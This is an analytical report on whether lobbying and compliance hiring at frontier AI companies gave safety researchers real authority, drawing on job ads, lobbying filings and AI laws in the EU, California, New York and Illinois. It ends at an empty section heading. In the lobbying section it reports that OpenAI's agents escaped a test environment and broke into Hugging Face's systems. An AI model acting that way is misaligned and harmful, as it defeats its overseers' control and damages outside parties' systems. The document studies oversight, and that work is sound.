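# Policy and compliance hiring and the authority of safety researchers at AI companies

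## Policy staff, safety researchers and the claim that connects them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the largest general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have built up large lobbying, legal and compliance departments, while governments in Europe and the United States wrote rules for their products. They also employ scientists who test the models for danger. Observers often read the growth of the legal and lobbying departments as a sign that regulation is changing how the companies behave. They may be right, but that growth does not show whether the scientists gained any say over what their employers train and release.

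Policy staff are the lobbyists, public-policy specialists and regulatory-relations managers who deal with governments. Compliance staff are the lawyers, auditors and managers who make sure the company meets its legal duties and can prove it. Technical safety researchers are the scientists and engineers who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and develop ways to make them safer. The researchers' *standing* is their practical power to change, delay or stop a training run or a release. It can rest on a *decision right*, a formal power to approve or block something, or on an executive's habit of listening to them. If researchers have only a right to advise, the company can release a model despite their warnings.

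### One model from plan to release

Suppose that a company copies its job descriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic and sets out to build a model called Kestrel. (Job advertisements are good evidence of how a company divides its work. They are poor evidence of power, since employers like to tell applicants that the post is important.)

While the company plans the training run, research leaders propose its size and data, and executives approve the money. Lawyers advise them. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for counsel to guide its computing team on copyright, privacy and cross-border data transfers, and to support the researchers who attack its models to find weaknesses. Compliance staff work out which laws will cover Kestrel, partly by calculating how much computation its training will use. According to a guide to frontier AI law by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced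 models, the EU's safety duties generally begin above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) of training, and California's above 10²⁶. Policy staff work on bills rather than on Kestrel. The policy counsel Anthropic sought, for example, was to follow new legislation and advise its External Affairs team. At this stage, the safety researchers can test only Kestrel's predecessors.

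Safety researchers' main work begins once training produces a usable version of a model. Anthropic's 2024 job posting *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* describes a role that involved working out how a model might do harm, building tests for that harm and turning the results into recommendations, but not making the decisions.

The company may then use Kestrel on its own code and experiments, months before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and EU rules as they stood in 2025 and finds that they focus on systems released to outside users, although high-stakes uses such as automated research can begin inside the company. METR notes that California does require large developers to submit regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Even so, most of the compliance team's deadlines fall around the launch,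 and a researcher who fears that Kestrel could escape control needs to be heard well before then.

More people become involved as the launch approaches. Engineers like OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* build the tools that measure risk and enforce safeguards in the live product. A coordinator, like OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*, keeps track of the risk tables, remedies, monitoring plans and decision points. Compliance lawyers translate statutes into product requirements, which is the core task of OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*. Another lawyer, like Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US*, is responsible for the documents that American law requires, including incident reports and published *safety frameworks*. A safety framework states which risks the company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. An editor writes the *system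 card*, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that the company publishes with the model.

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, which then makes the decision. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated all governance of safety under this group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). If Kestrel's maker follows the same pattern, the people who ran the tests can influence the decision only through a committee's advice. They may still get their way every time, but the organisation chart would not show whether they do.

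### Jobs that fall between the groups

Work on system cards blurs the division between policy staff and safety researchers. OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* describes an editor in the safety organisation, though OpenAI's careers page lists the job under Marketing. The editor works with researchers, red-teamers, lawyers, policy experts and product marketers, and judges which caveats to highlight and where a claim needs more support. This gives the editor real influence over what outsiders learn about a model, but influence over whether it ships only in so far as a gap in a draft leads someone to run another test. Some people also move between policy and safety work. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, Robinson led OpenAI's policy planning before he worked on its system cards.

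Part of the trouble is that "policy" at these companies can mean either public policy, which is the work of lobbyists, or the rules for what a model may say and do. OpenAI has advertised a model-policy job within its research teams. The person in that job sorts types of content into categories that directly inform training, and also represents the team in documents for global affairs. Another OpenAI job combines long-range safety research with launch reviews and contributions to system cards. OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* listing describes a team whose researchers try to turn vague policy problems, such as how to gather public views on a model's values, into technical ones. A count of job titles containing "policy" would group some of these people with the lobbyists.

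Teams that prevent misuse raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic's job listing *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* says that its Safeguards organisation writes usage rules, builds tests and runs the systems that detect and stop abuse. Another listing, *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk*, describes a manager in that organisation who assesses new products for safety risks and presses other teams for remedies. These people can change a product, but much of their attention goes to what users do with a model, such as spreading extremist material or endangering children. A company could give them a lot of authority over misuse and still ignore a researcher who wanted to halt a training run.

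Anthropic also advertised one hybrid job twice in 2026, with very different requirements. In January, under the title *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company wanted a "pragmatic generalist" with a deep understanding of catastrophic risk to help run the Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. By the middle of the year, in a second *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* advertisement, it wanted someone with at least eight years in compliance or governance programmes, who would track each model's obligations, see risk reports through to publication and take new versions of the policy through Board approval. The top of the salary range fell from $285,000 to $235,000. The two advertisements may describe different openings on one team, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They do show that a job with the same title and the same framework can look like either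 safety work or compliance work.

California's legislators avoided this problem by ignoring job titles. Their frontier AI law, SB 53, gives special whistleblower protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as quoted in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. By that test, Anthropic's programme manager is probably safety staff, and the lawyer who handles incident reports may be too. Sorting by function is the better method here as well, but in-between jobs should be sorted by what their holders can change. Someone who tests Kestrel or builds its safeguards does technical safety work, whatever their department, while someone who only records the results does not. Many jobs mix both, so a count of "safety staff" that doesn't explain how it classified them could be made to show either growth or decline.

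### The inference and its missing step

The argument that links the hiring of lawyers to the authority of safety researchers is that regulation advanced, companies hired people to deal with it, and safety therefore gained influence inside the companies.

Regulation did advance after 2023, when the industry's safety promises were largely voluntary. California's governor vetoed a demanding safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 in September 2025, as the law firm Fisher Phillips recounts in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement a year later, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet them. New York and Illinois have followed with laws that start to take effect in 2027. *Regulatory momentum* here means the passing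 of binding rules, or a credible prospect of it.

The hiring is real too, but "people to deal with it" can mean people doing opposite jobs. A company that expects a strict law can hire an auditor to help it comply or a lobbyist to help defeat the bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that two former OpenAI employees wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. Both kinds of hire are responses to regulatory momentum, but only the auditor has an obvious connection with safer models.

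The larger gap in the claim is between hiring policy and compliance staff and safety researchers gaining authority. Hiring a lawyer does not in itself give a researcher a veto, a larger share of the chips or earlier access to the model. For the claim to hold, there must be some way for the new staff's influence to pass to the researchers.

Compliance work could plausibly strengthen the position of safety researchers in several ways. Laws that require risk assessments create demand for results that mostly come from technical staff, and a company that cannot file its report without its evaluators has a reason to keep them content. Legal penalties may also help. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives the legal department a reason to support a researcher who objects that the company promised to run a test. That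 reason is limited, because the stricter tier of the law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The programme manager in Anthropic's later advertisement is also supposed to collect the safeguard and security reviews before each launch and raise gaps early enough for others to act. If that works as described, compliance work helps safety findings reach the people who make decisions.

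Supporters of regulation often argue that it would maintain existing safety practice, which is a more modest claim than that it would give safety researchers more power. Andrews's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quotes Anthropic's warning that without the law, laboratories could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. The law might prevent this without making any researcher more powerful, and Anthropic said that it already followed the standards in the bill. Robinson went further after he left OpenAI, concluding that AI safety also needs incentives from outside the companies, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. His reason was that he and his colleagues were too busy with the systems in front of them to attempt larger changes. He does not report that outside pressure has already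 worked.

*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* usefully spells out the steps. In one path it describes, a standards body makes the state of the art in safety public, which makes it easier for companies to adopt good practices, so they can behave more safely. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last is only that companies can behave more safely, not that they will.

New rules can also give compliance staff more influence without giving safety researchers any. Kevin Frazier, speaking to Lawfare about compliance costs, said that the largest companies have whole teams to follow new rules and will generally get past whatever hurdles appear. For these companies, a law may be mainly a job for the legal department. In *Compliance Program Manager*, OpenAI names Legal, Security, People, Finance and operations as its compliance team's partners and doesn't mention safety research, though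 its product-compliance lawyers do work with Safety. Researchers' influence also depends on what auditors check. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and METR points out that the auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) see value in auditing both models and governance, but judge governance audits cheaper and less disruptive because they don't directly constrain technical systems. A company that wanted only the certificate would therefore have reason to choose a governance audit.

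One group can gain strength while the other loses it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked there on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, only about 16 remained that August, while the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had gained influence over what researchers could publish. This is one critic's account, with his own rough numbers, and OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. The account also predates SB 53 and the EU's duties, so it cannot show how researchers fare under binding rules. If he was roughly right, though, the strength of one group cannot be inferred from that of the other.

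### Four measures of standing

Formal decision rights are the easiest measure of authority to look up. They cover who can block a training run or a release, who can overrule that person, and whether this is written in the company's framework. Advice from a committee counts for less than a veto, and a veto that the chief executive can lift counts for less than one that only the board can lift. Formal rights can mislead in both directions, because a company may never let anyone use them, or it may fix problems early because someone could use them.

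Safety researchers also need access, because they cannot object to what they have not seen. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might want into four levels, which run from organisation charts to internal reports, then staff interviews and incident records, and finally technical material (test results, logs and code). The Code of Practice is more specific about evaluators. METR explains that, where appropriate, they should have the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. The Code also recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. If a company gives a team Kestrel three days before launch, it is in effect telling the team that its findings will not matter much.

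The Code calls for adequate resources, meaning people and computing power, but what counts as adequate is open to argument. A safety team's share of its company's resources is more informative than the total, since the team can double in size while the company quadruples. Resources also don't guarantee standing within the company. *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical small safety team with perhaps 3% of its company's computing budget and little political capital. Anything the team introduces must use few resources and be easy to follow, because colleagues will undo whatever slows them down. This is a recognisable position, in which researchers are busy with safety work but cannot make anyone wait for it.

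The remaining measure is whether the researchers' findings changed a decision, such as by stopping a training run, delaying a release or adding a safeguard. This measure should carry the most weight, but it is the hardest to apply. If a team wins its argument in private two months before the launch date, outsiders may see no delay, while a company whose product is late has a strong incentive to attribute the delay to caution. According to Playtech, OpenAI says it can stop training or postpone a release when it sees a need to slow down, but the statement doesn't specify whose judgment within the company triggers that decision. Regulation is also hard to credit, because other events can give researchers influence. If a company delays a model after a public security breach, its researchers may well have had standing that week, but the breach could have given it to them. To support the inference,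 a case has to show that researchers changed the decision and that the law, or the prospect of one, helped them do it.

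## Hiring and lobbying records

The hiring of policy staff is the easiest step in that argument to document. Companies announce senior appointments and must report their federal lobbying every quarter under American law. Together, these sources show how fast the policy side grew and give some idea of why, but neither covers safety researchers.

### Policy teams since 2023

OpenAI's global affairs department, which deals with governments, grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by mid-2024, and the company planned to have 50 by the end of that year, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, which relays what the company told the Financial Times. Robinson, who then led policy planning, said that OpenAI had only three people for public policy when ChatGPT had 100 million users. Senior people who wanted to talk to the company could not reach anyone.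 A company in that position would have had to hire even if no legislature had been drafting AI laws.

Many of OpenAI's policy recruits came from politics or other technology companies. Chan Park arrived from Microsoft in November 2023 to lead policy for the United States and Canada. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported that Chris Lehane, who had worked for the Clinton administration and Airbnb, joined in April 2024. Computing mentions complaints in the industry that generic technology lobbyists were replacing specialists in AI policy. If the complaints were accurate, the department was losing the people best able to understand safety researchers' arguments.

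OpenAI kept hiring senior policy and lobbying staff in 2026. In January it made Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, its vice-president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). By April it had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) links those hires to fights over data centres and energy, which called for a larger presence in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports three more recruits for state policy, one each for the Northeast, the Southeast and cyber defence.

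Anthropic has described its hiring plans in multiples instead of headcounts. In 2025 it planned to double its Washington staff and open an office there the next year, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*. In 2026 it said it was tripling its policy team, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*. Neither article gives a starting figure, so the tripling could mean going from 10 people to 30 or from 40 to 120. The two multiples can't be combined into sixfold growth, because the 2025 plan covered everyone in Washington, including people working on products and on trust and safety, while the 2026 plan covered the policy team.

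Lobbyist counts allow a rough comparison with Google and Meta. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 88 lobbyists and Meta had 86, while Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 133 combined (Fortune, 2026). These figures don't include Elon Musk's xAI. They also don't measure the size of policy departments, since most policy staff are not registered lobbyists. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names four in-house lobbyists for the last quarter of 2025, but more than a year earlier the company's global affairs team had 35 people.

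### Growth against the whole workforce

A team that goes from 3 people to 35 has grown almost twelvefold (35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.7). Its share of the company has risen only if the company as a whole grew more slowly than that. Computing gives no workforce totals for the two dates, so suppose, purely to show the calculation, that OpenAI had 400 employees in early 2023 and 1,200 in mid-2024:

- Early 2023: 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75% of the workforce.
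- Mid-2024: 35 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 2.9% of the workforce.

On these invented totals, the policy team's share of employees rose by a factor of about 3.9. The remaining factor of three came from the company's growth, so reporting only the team's twelvefold growth would overstate the shift toward policy. The share would still have risen under most other assumptions. If OpenAI had started with 400 employees, it would have needed almost 4,700 by mid-2024 to keep the share level, which is more than it had two years later.

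*OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI carries out that plan, its policy team would have to grow by more than 78% over the same period to become a larger share of the workforce. A few prominent appointments can't show that it did. Anthropic's tripling must also be adjusted for total headcount growth, as must any comparison with the number of safety researchers.

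### What a lobbying disclosure covers

A company with its own lobbyists files a report with Congress each quarter. It must report its total lobbying spending, which companies round to the nearest $10,000, as well as the topics, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the names of its lobbyists, along with certain government posts they have held. It doesn't have to divide the total by topic. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 gives a total of $890,000 and lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, but doesn't show how much the company spent on each.

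The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 also defines a lobbyist narrowly, counting employees only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time over three months on lobbying. Someone who writes position papers in Washington or meets regulators in Brussels may therefore never appear in the disclosures. The Act also does not cover lobbying of state legislatures, which is a serious gap because the binding American rules on frontier models are state laws. OpenAI's new directors for the Northeast and Southeast could spend all year on state bills without adding to the company's federal total under the Act's own definitions.

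Anthropic (2026) named seven lobbyists, three of them new, in its filing for the first quarter of 2026. All three had worked for Congress, and two had also served in the Biden administration, one as a White House liaison to the Senate and the other at the Defense Department. OpenAI's four in-house lobbyists are also former congressional staff, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying records. The companies presumably hired these people for their knowledge of Congress, and nothing in their listed careers suggests that they could judge a dangerous-capability test.

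Broader counts of "AI lobbyists" are even less useful for this question. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. Its count included anyone whose disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres even once. This method measures interest in the subject reasonably well, but it includes many organisations that have never trained a model. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) noted that the professional baseball and hockey leagues were already listing AI in their disclosures in 2023.

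### Totals for OpenAI and Anthropic

In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI spent about twice as much on federal lobbying as it had in all of 2024, and Anthropic spent almost eight times as much as it had that year. The table gives the amounts from the companies' own filings, in thousands of dollars.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 340 | |
| Q2 2024 | 480 | |
| Q3 2024 | 430 | |
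| Q4 2024 | 510 | |
| **All of 2024** | **1,760** | **720** |
| Q1 2025 | 560 | 360 |
| Q2 2025 | 620 | 910 |
| Q3 2025 | 920 | 1,010 |
| Q4 2025 | 890 | about 800 |
| **All of 2025** | **2,990** | **about 3,100** |
| Q1 2026 | 1,020 | 1,560 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,200 | 1,970 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,530 | 2,110 |

The OpenAI figures up to the third quarter of 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial site, and match Axios (2025) for the first half of that year. Anthropic's 2024 total comes from PowerMap (2026), another unofficial compilation. Its figures for the first two quarters of 2025 come from Axios (2025), and its third-quarter figure comes from Legis1. Its fourth-quarter figure is the annual total in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) minus the first three quarters. For 2026, OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks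 corporate influence, and its second-quarter figure comes from Axios. Anthropic's second-quarter figure is the half-year total in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) minus the amount in its first-quarter filing. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae, a Spanish-language news site.

These sums have grown a lot but are still small. Anthropic put its annual recurring revenue at $5 billion in 2025 and spent about 0.06% of that amount on lobbying over the whole year. A company can multiply a budget this small without really changing its priorities, so the growth rates are weak evidence of who has power inside it.

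The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported a larger total after reviewing the third-quarter disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in October 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million, up 23% on the previous quarter and 61% on a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million, including $2.15 million from Nvidia. Infobae attributed the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it can't explain the $1.71 million gap, because each company's filed figure already reflects the definition it uses.

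More likely, POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms report in their own filings. Other published totals include these fees. Ithildin's total for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 is about $6.95 million, of which $5.01 million comes from OpenAI's own filings and the rest from three outside firms. POGO's growth rate also implies a total of about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, when the companies' own reports came to about $3.8 million. The gap between POGO's figure and the companies' reports therefore roughly doubled in a year, which is what we would expect if the companies were using outside firms more.

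This is an inference from the arithmetic, and POGO has not confirmed it. If it is right, the larger total may count some money twice, because companies following federal guidance include payments to outside firms in their own figures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own filings are the safer way to track growth in their lobbying spending.

### What the lobbyists worked on

If AI safety rules drove all this spending, they should dominate the topics. They don't. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 has 25 entries in its longest list of issues. Sorted by their titles, they fall out roughly like this:

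| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Export controls, chips and the copying of models | 6 |
| Defence, intelligence and government purchasing | 5 |
| Possible safety rules for frontier models | 5 |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 |
| Children's safety online | 2 |
| Energy, health care and the federal budget | 3 |

The third row is a generous count that includes general entries on reliability and cybersecurity, legislation and standards, and oversight, as well as two bills about national-security safeguards and threats to critical infrastructure. Entries are a crude measure because one may represent a single email and another three months' work, and because a defence bill can contain a clause on testing models. Even so, the company, which calls itself an AI safety company, listed more entries on export controls and related matters than on anything that could be a safety rule.

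The government is also a customer. Anthropic's entry on procurement mentions the Pentagon, "supply chain risk" and acceptable use. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and within days Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to the Trump administration, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ben's Bites. The lobbying contract arose from a dispute with the government as a customer. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), Tony Samp, who lobbies for OpenAI at the law firm DLA Piper, called the government a "gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology.

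Data centres are another cause of the growth in lobbying. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted three OpenAI lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and links the increase to the surge in construction. The 18 probably include lobbyists at outside firms, which would explain why OpenAI's own report lists only four. Copyright also recurs in OpenAI's filings. A ruling or law on training data could cost the company a great deal of money whether or not its models are dangerous.

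Lobbying entries on export controls are hard to classify. The term usually refers to limits on selling advanced chips abroad, which Anthropic supports. But Axios reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and its models went offline. According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times described the government as halting the launch of the company's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. After that, an entry on export controls could be about chips for China or about whether Anthropic may release its own product, a restriction very close to a safety rule.

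OpenAI's lobbying topics moved in the same direction. Its filing for the second quarter of 2026 listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. In the third quarter it added cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, mechanisms for overseeing AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Infobae notes that the change followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By this account, the security failure did at least as much as legislation to add safety to OpenAI's lobbying agenda.

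If AI rules were the main reason for the growth in lobbying, spending by Google and Meta should also have risen steeply, since they face many of the same rules. Meta's spending rose about 16%, from $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Google's rose from $3 million to $3.6 million between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and was about the same in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic, which had only just registered to lobby in 2023, increased its spending roughly fortyfold between 2023 and 2026. Much of the apparent response to regulation is probably two young companies setting up the Washington offices that older ones already had. This comparison is rough and isn't conclusive,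 because Google and Meta could have moved existing lobbyists on to AI without spending more.

Regulation explains some of the hiring well. OpenAI's state-level recruits arrived amid a wave of state bills, and Lehane's stated plan is for large states to adopt similar rules that add up to a national standard. Axios credits the company with influencing the transparency laws in California and New York. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, while it was lobbying on AI provisions in a federal budget bill that at one stage would have blocked states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two of the four aims Anthropic gave for its larger policy team, a clear federal framework and transparency about models, were also regulatory. The other two were chip exports and protection for electricity customers.

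None of this shows that the lobbyists wanted stricter rules. Anthropic backed SB 53 and has asked Congress for mandatory disclosure of safety practices, while OpenAI opposed giving European regulators access to pre-training data. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about "deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry. Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI also collaborated with the White House on a June 2026 executive order that lets companies submit models before release for a government cybersecurity review of up to 30 days. This work concerned how and when models are released, but the framework is voluntary and gives a role to government testers, not to OpenAI's own researchers.

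These totals exclude election money, which pays for campaigns rather than compliance or safety staff. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-linked super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is almost five times POGO's estimate of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying from the beginning of 2024. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI among the developers that gave, but OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) that it had made no donations to super PACs or candidates. It described its president Greg Brockman's support for the group Leading the Future as personal.

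### Lawyers and compliance staff

Much less public information exists about companies' legal and compliance departments than about their lobbying. American companies have to file quarterly reports on lobbying but not on how many compliance staff they employ, so outsiders rely on job advertisements and occasional announcements.

The advertisements described earlier for compliance managers and regulatory lawyers are reasonable evidence that the work exists. These jobs are tied to AI rules much more directly than lobbying on data centres is. But an advertisement doesn't show how large the team is, or whether the company is adding a post or replacing someone who left. Two advertisements may even be for the same vacancy. The listings therefore don't support a growth figure like the one for OpenAI's policy team.

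Counting the lawyers who joined OpenAI would put both O'Leary and Park in the wrong group. O'Leary came from the law firm Jenner & Block, but her job is in global policy. Park was once general counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but OpenAI lists him as a lobbyist.

Even the lobbying reports, which are themselves a small compliance task, show little about who does compliance work. Nicole Diaz signed OpenAI's report for the end of 2025, but the form doesn't give her position, and its contact address is at an outside law firm. Anthony Cimino signed Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 and is also one of the lobbyists listed in it.

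It is plausible that these companies have built large compliance departments, but this is poorly documented. The best hiring numbers cover policy staff instead.

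## What AI laws require companies to staff and decide

Legal texts are better evidence of compliance work than job advertisements, because a company has to do the work whether or not it advertises. They rarely specify how many people a company needs, but they show which tasks it must do and which choices lawmakers left to management. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 gives safety researchers a right to block a training run or a release, and the newer state laws largely copy California's. The Code goes furthest, because a company that signs it may proceed only after finding the risks acceptable, although the company's executives can make that finding themselves.

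### Five texts and their status

The EU's Code dates from July 2025. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

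SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the revised version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

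New York now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York differs more in enforcement. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the department has broad power to write further rules. Those rules might specify who inside a company must approve what, but until they do, New York's framework duties create the same jobs as California's.

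Illinois copied much of both laws in SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and added a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, would have required yearly audits from 2030. A California State Assembly committee explained that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final California law has no audit requirement. Illinois's audits will start in 2028, two years earlier than the California draft proposed.

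California, New York and Illinois have similar AI safety laws, so a company that has built a team to comply with California's SB 53 can reuse most of that team's work in the other two states. It should therefore not need three times the compliance staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers operate in all of them.

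The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement rather than a law, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Presumably, compliance managers would run the controls, an outside firm would check them and directors would read the results. Researchers might supply evidence.

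| Text | Legal force | When it applies | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary route to showing compliance with binding duties | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In use |
| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | Signed and amended, not yet in force |
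| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in force |
| White House accord | Voluntary | 29 September 2026 (date of signing) | Signed, not legally enforceable |

### Reports, records and the people who produce them

Most of the duties in these texts are to publish, report or keep records. The texts rarely name a job, so the right-hand column of the next table is inferred from job descriptions OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

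| Duty | Work it creates | Staff likely to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year (California, New York) | Set thresholds, draft the text, justify changes | Researchers propose thresholds; lawyers and programme managers do the rest |
| Publish a transparency report by launch (California, New York) | Test the model and summarise the results | Researchers test; editors and lawyers write |
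| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (California) | Assess models that staff already use | Researchers assess; regulatory lawyers file |
| Give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model (Code) | Document tests, safeguards and reasons for proceeding | Researchers and security engineers, with compliance staff |
| Report serious incidents (California, Code) | Detect the incident, find its cause, meet the deadline | Engineers and researchers investigate; compliance staff file |
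| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois) | Collect evidence and close gaps | Compliance staff and an outside auditor |

Safety researchers contribute to most of these tasks, but mainly by supplying work for others to use. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Safety researchers can supply the assessments for a lawyer to summarise. But the law allows the company to publish the summary when it releases the model, which is too late for a warning in the summary to affect the launch.

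The EU's Model Report requires far more technical detail. Samwald and colleagues call for all relevant test results, an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Few lawyers could write such a report without help from the people who ran the tests. The company sends the report to the AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith and has received an interim version explaining why the company went ahead.

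Incident reporting creates a different kind of work because the deadlines are short. California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code, a company has two days to report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A compliance officer can fill in the form, but working out whether the model caused the disruption is a technical job. Companies therefore need researchers or engineers they can call on at short notice, though this doesn't give companies a reason to follow their instructions.

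Legislators also weakened some of SB 53's duties before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, among other changes. They also took risk assessments for internally used models out of public view, and companies now send summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A researcher worried about one of these models can no longer count on public pressure, although early warnings about them might do the most good.

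### Where the law reaches the decision

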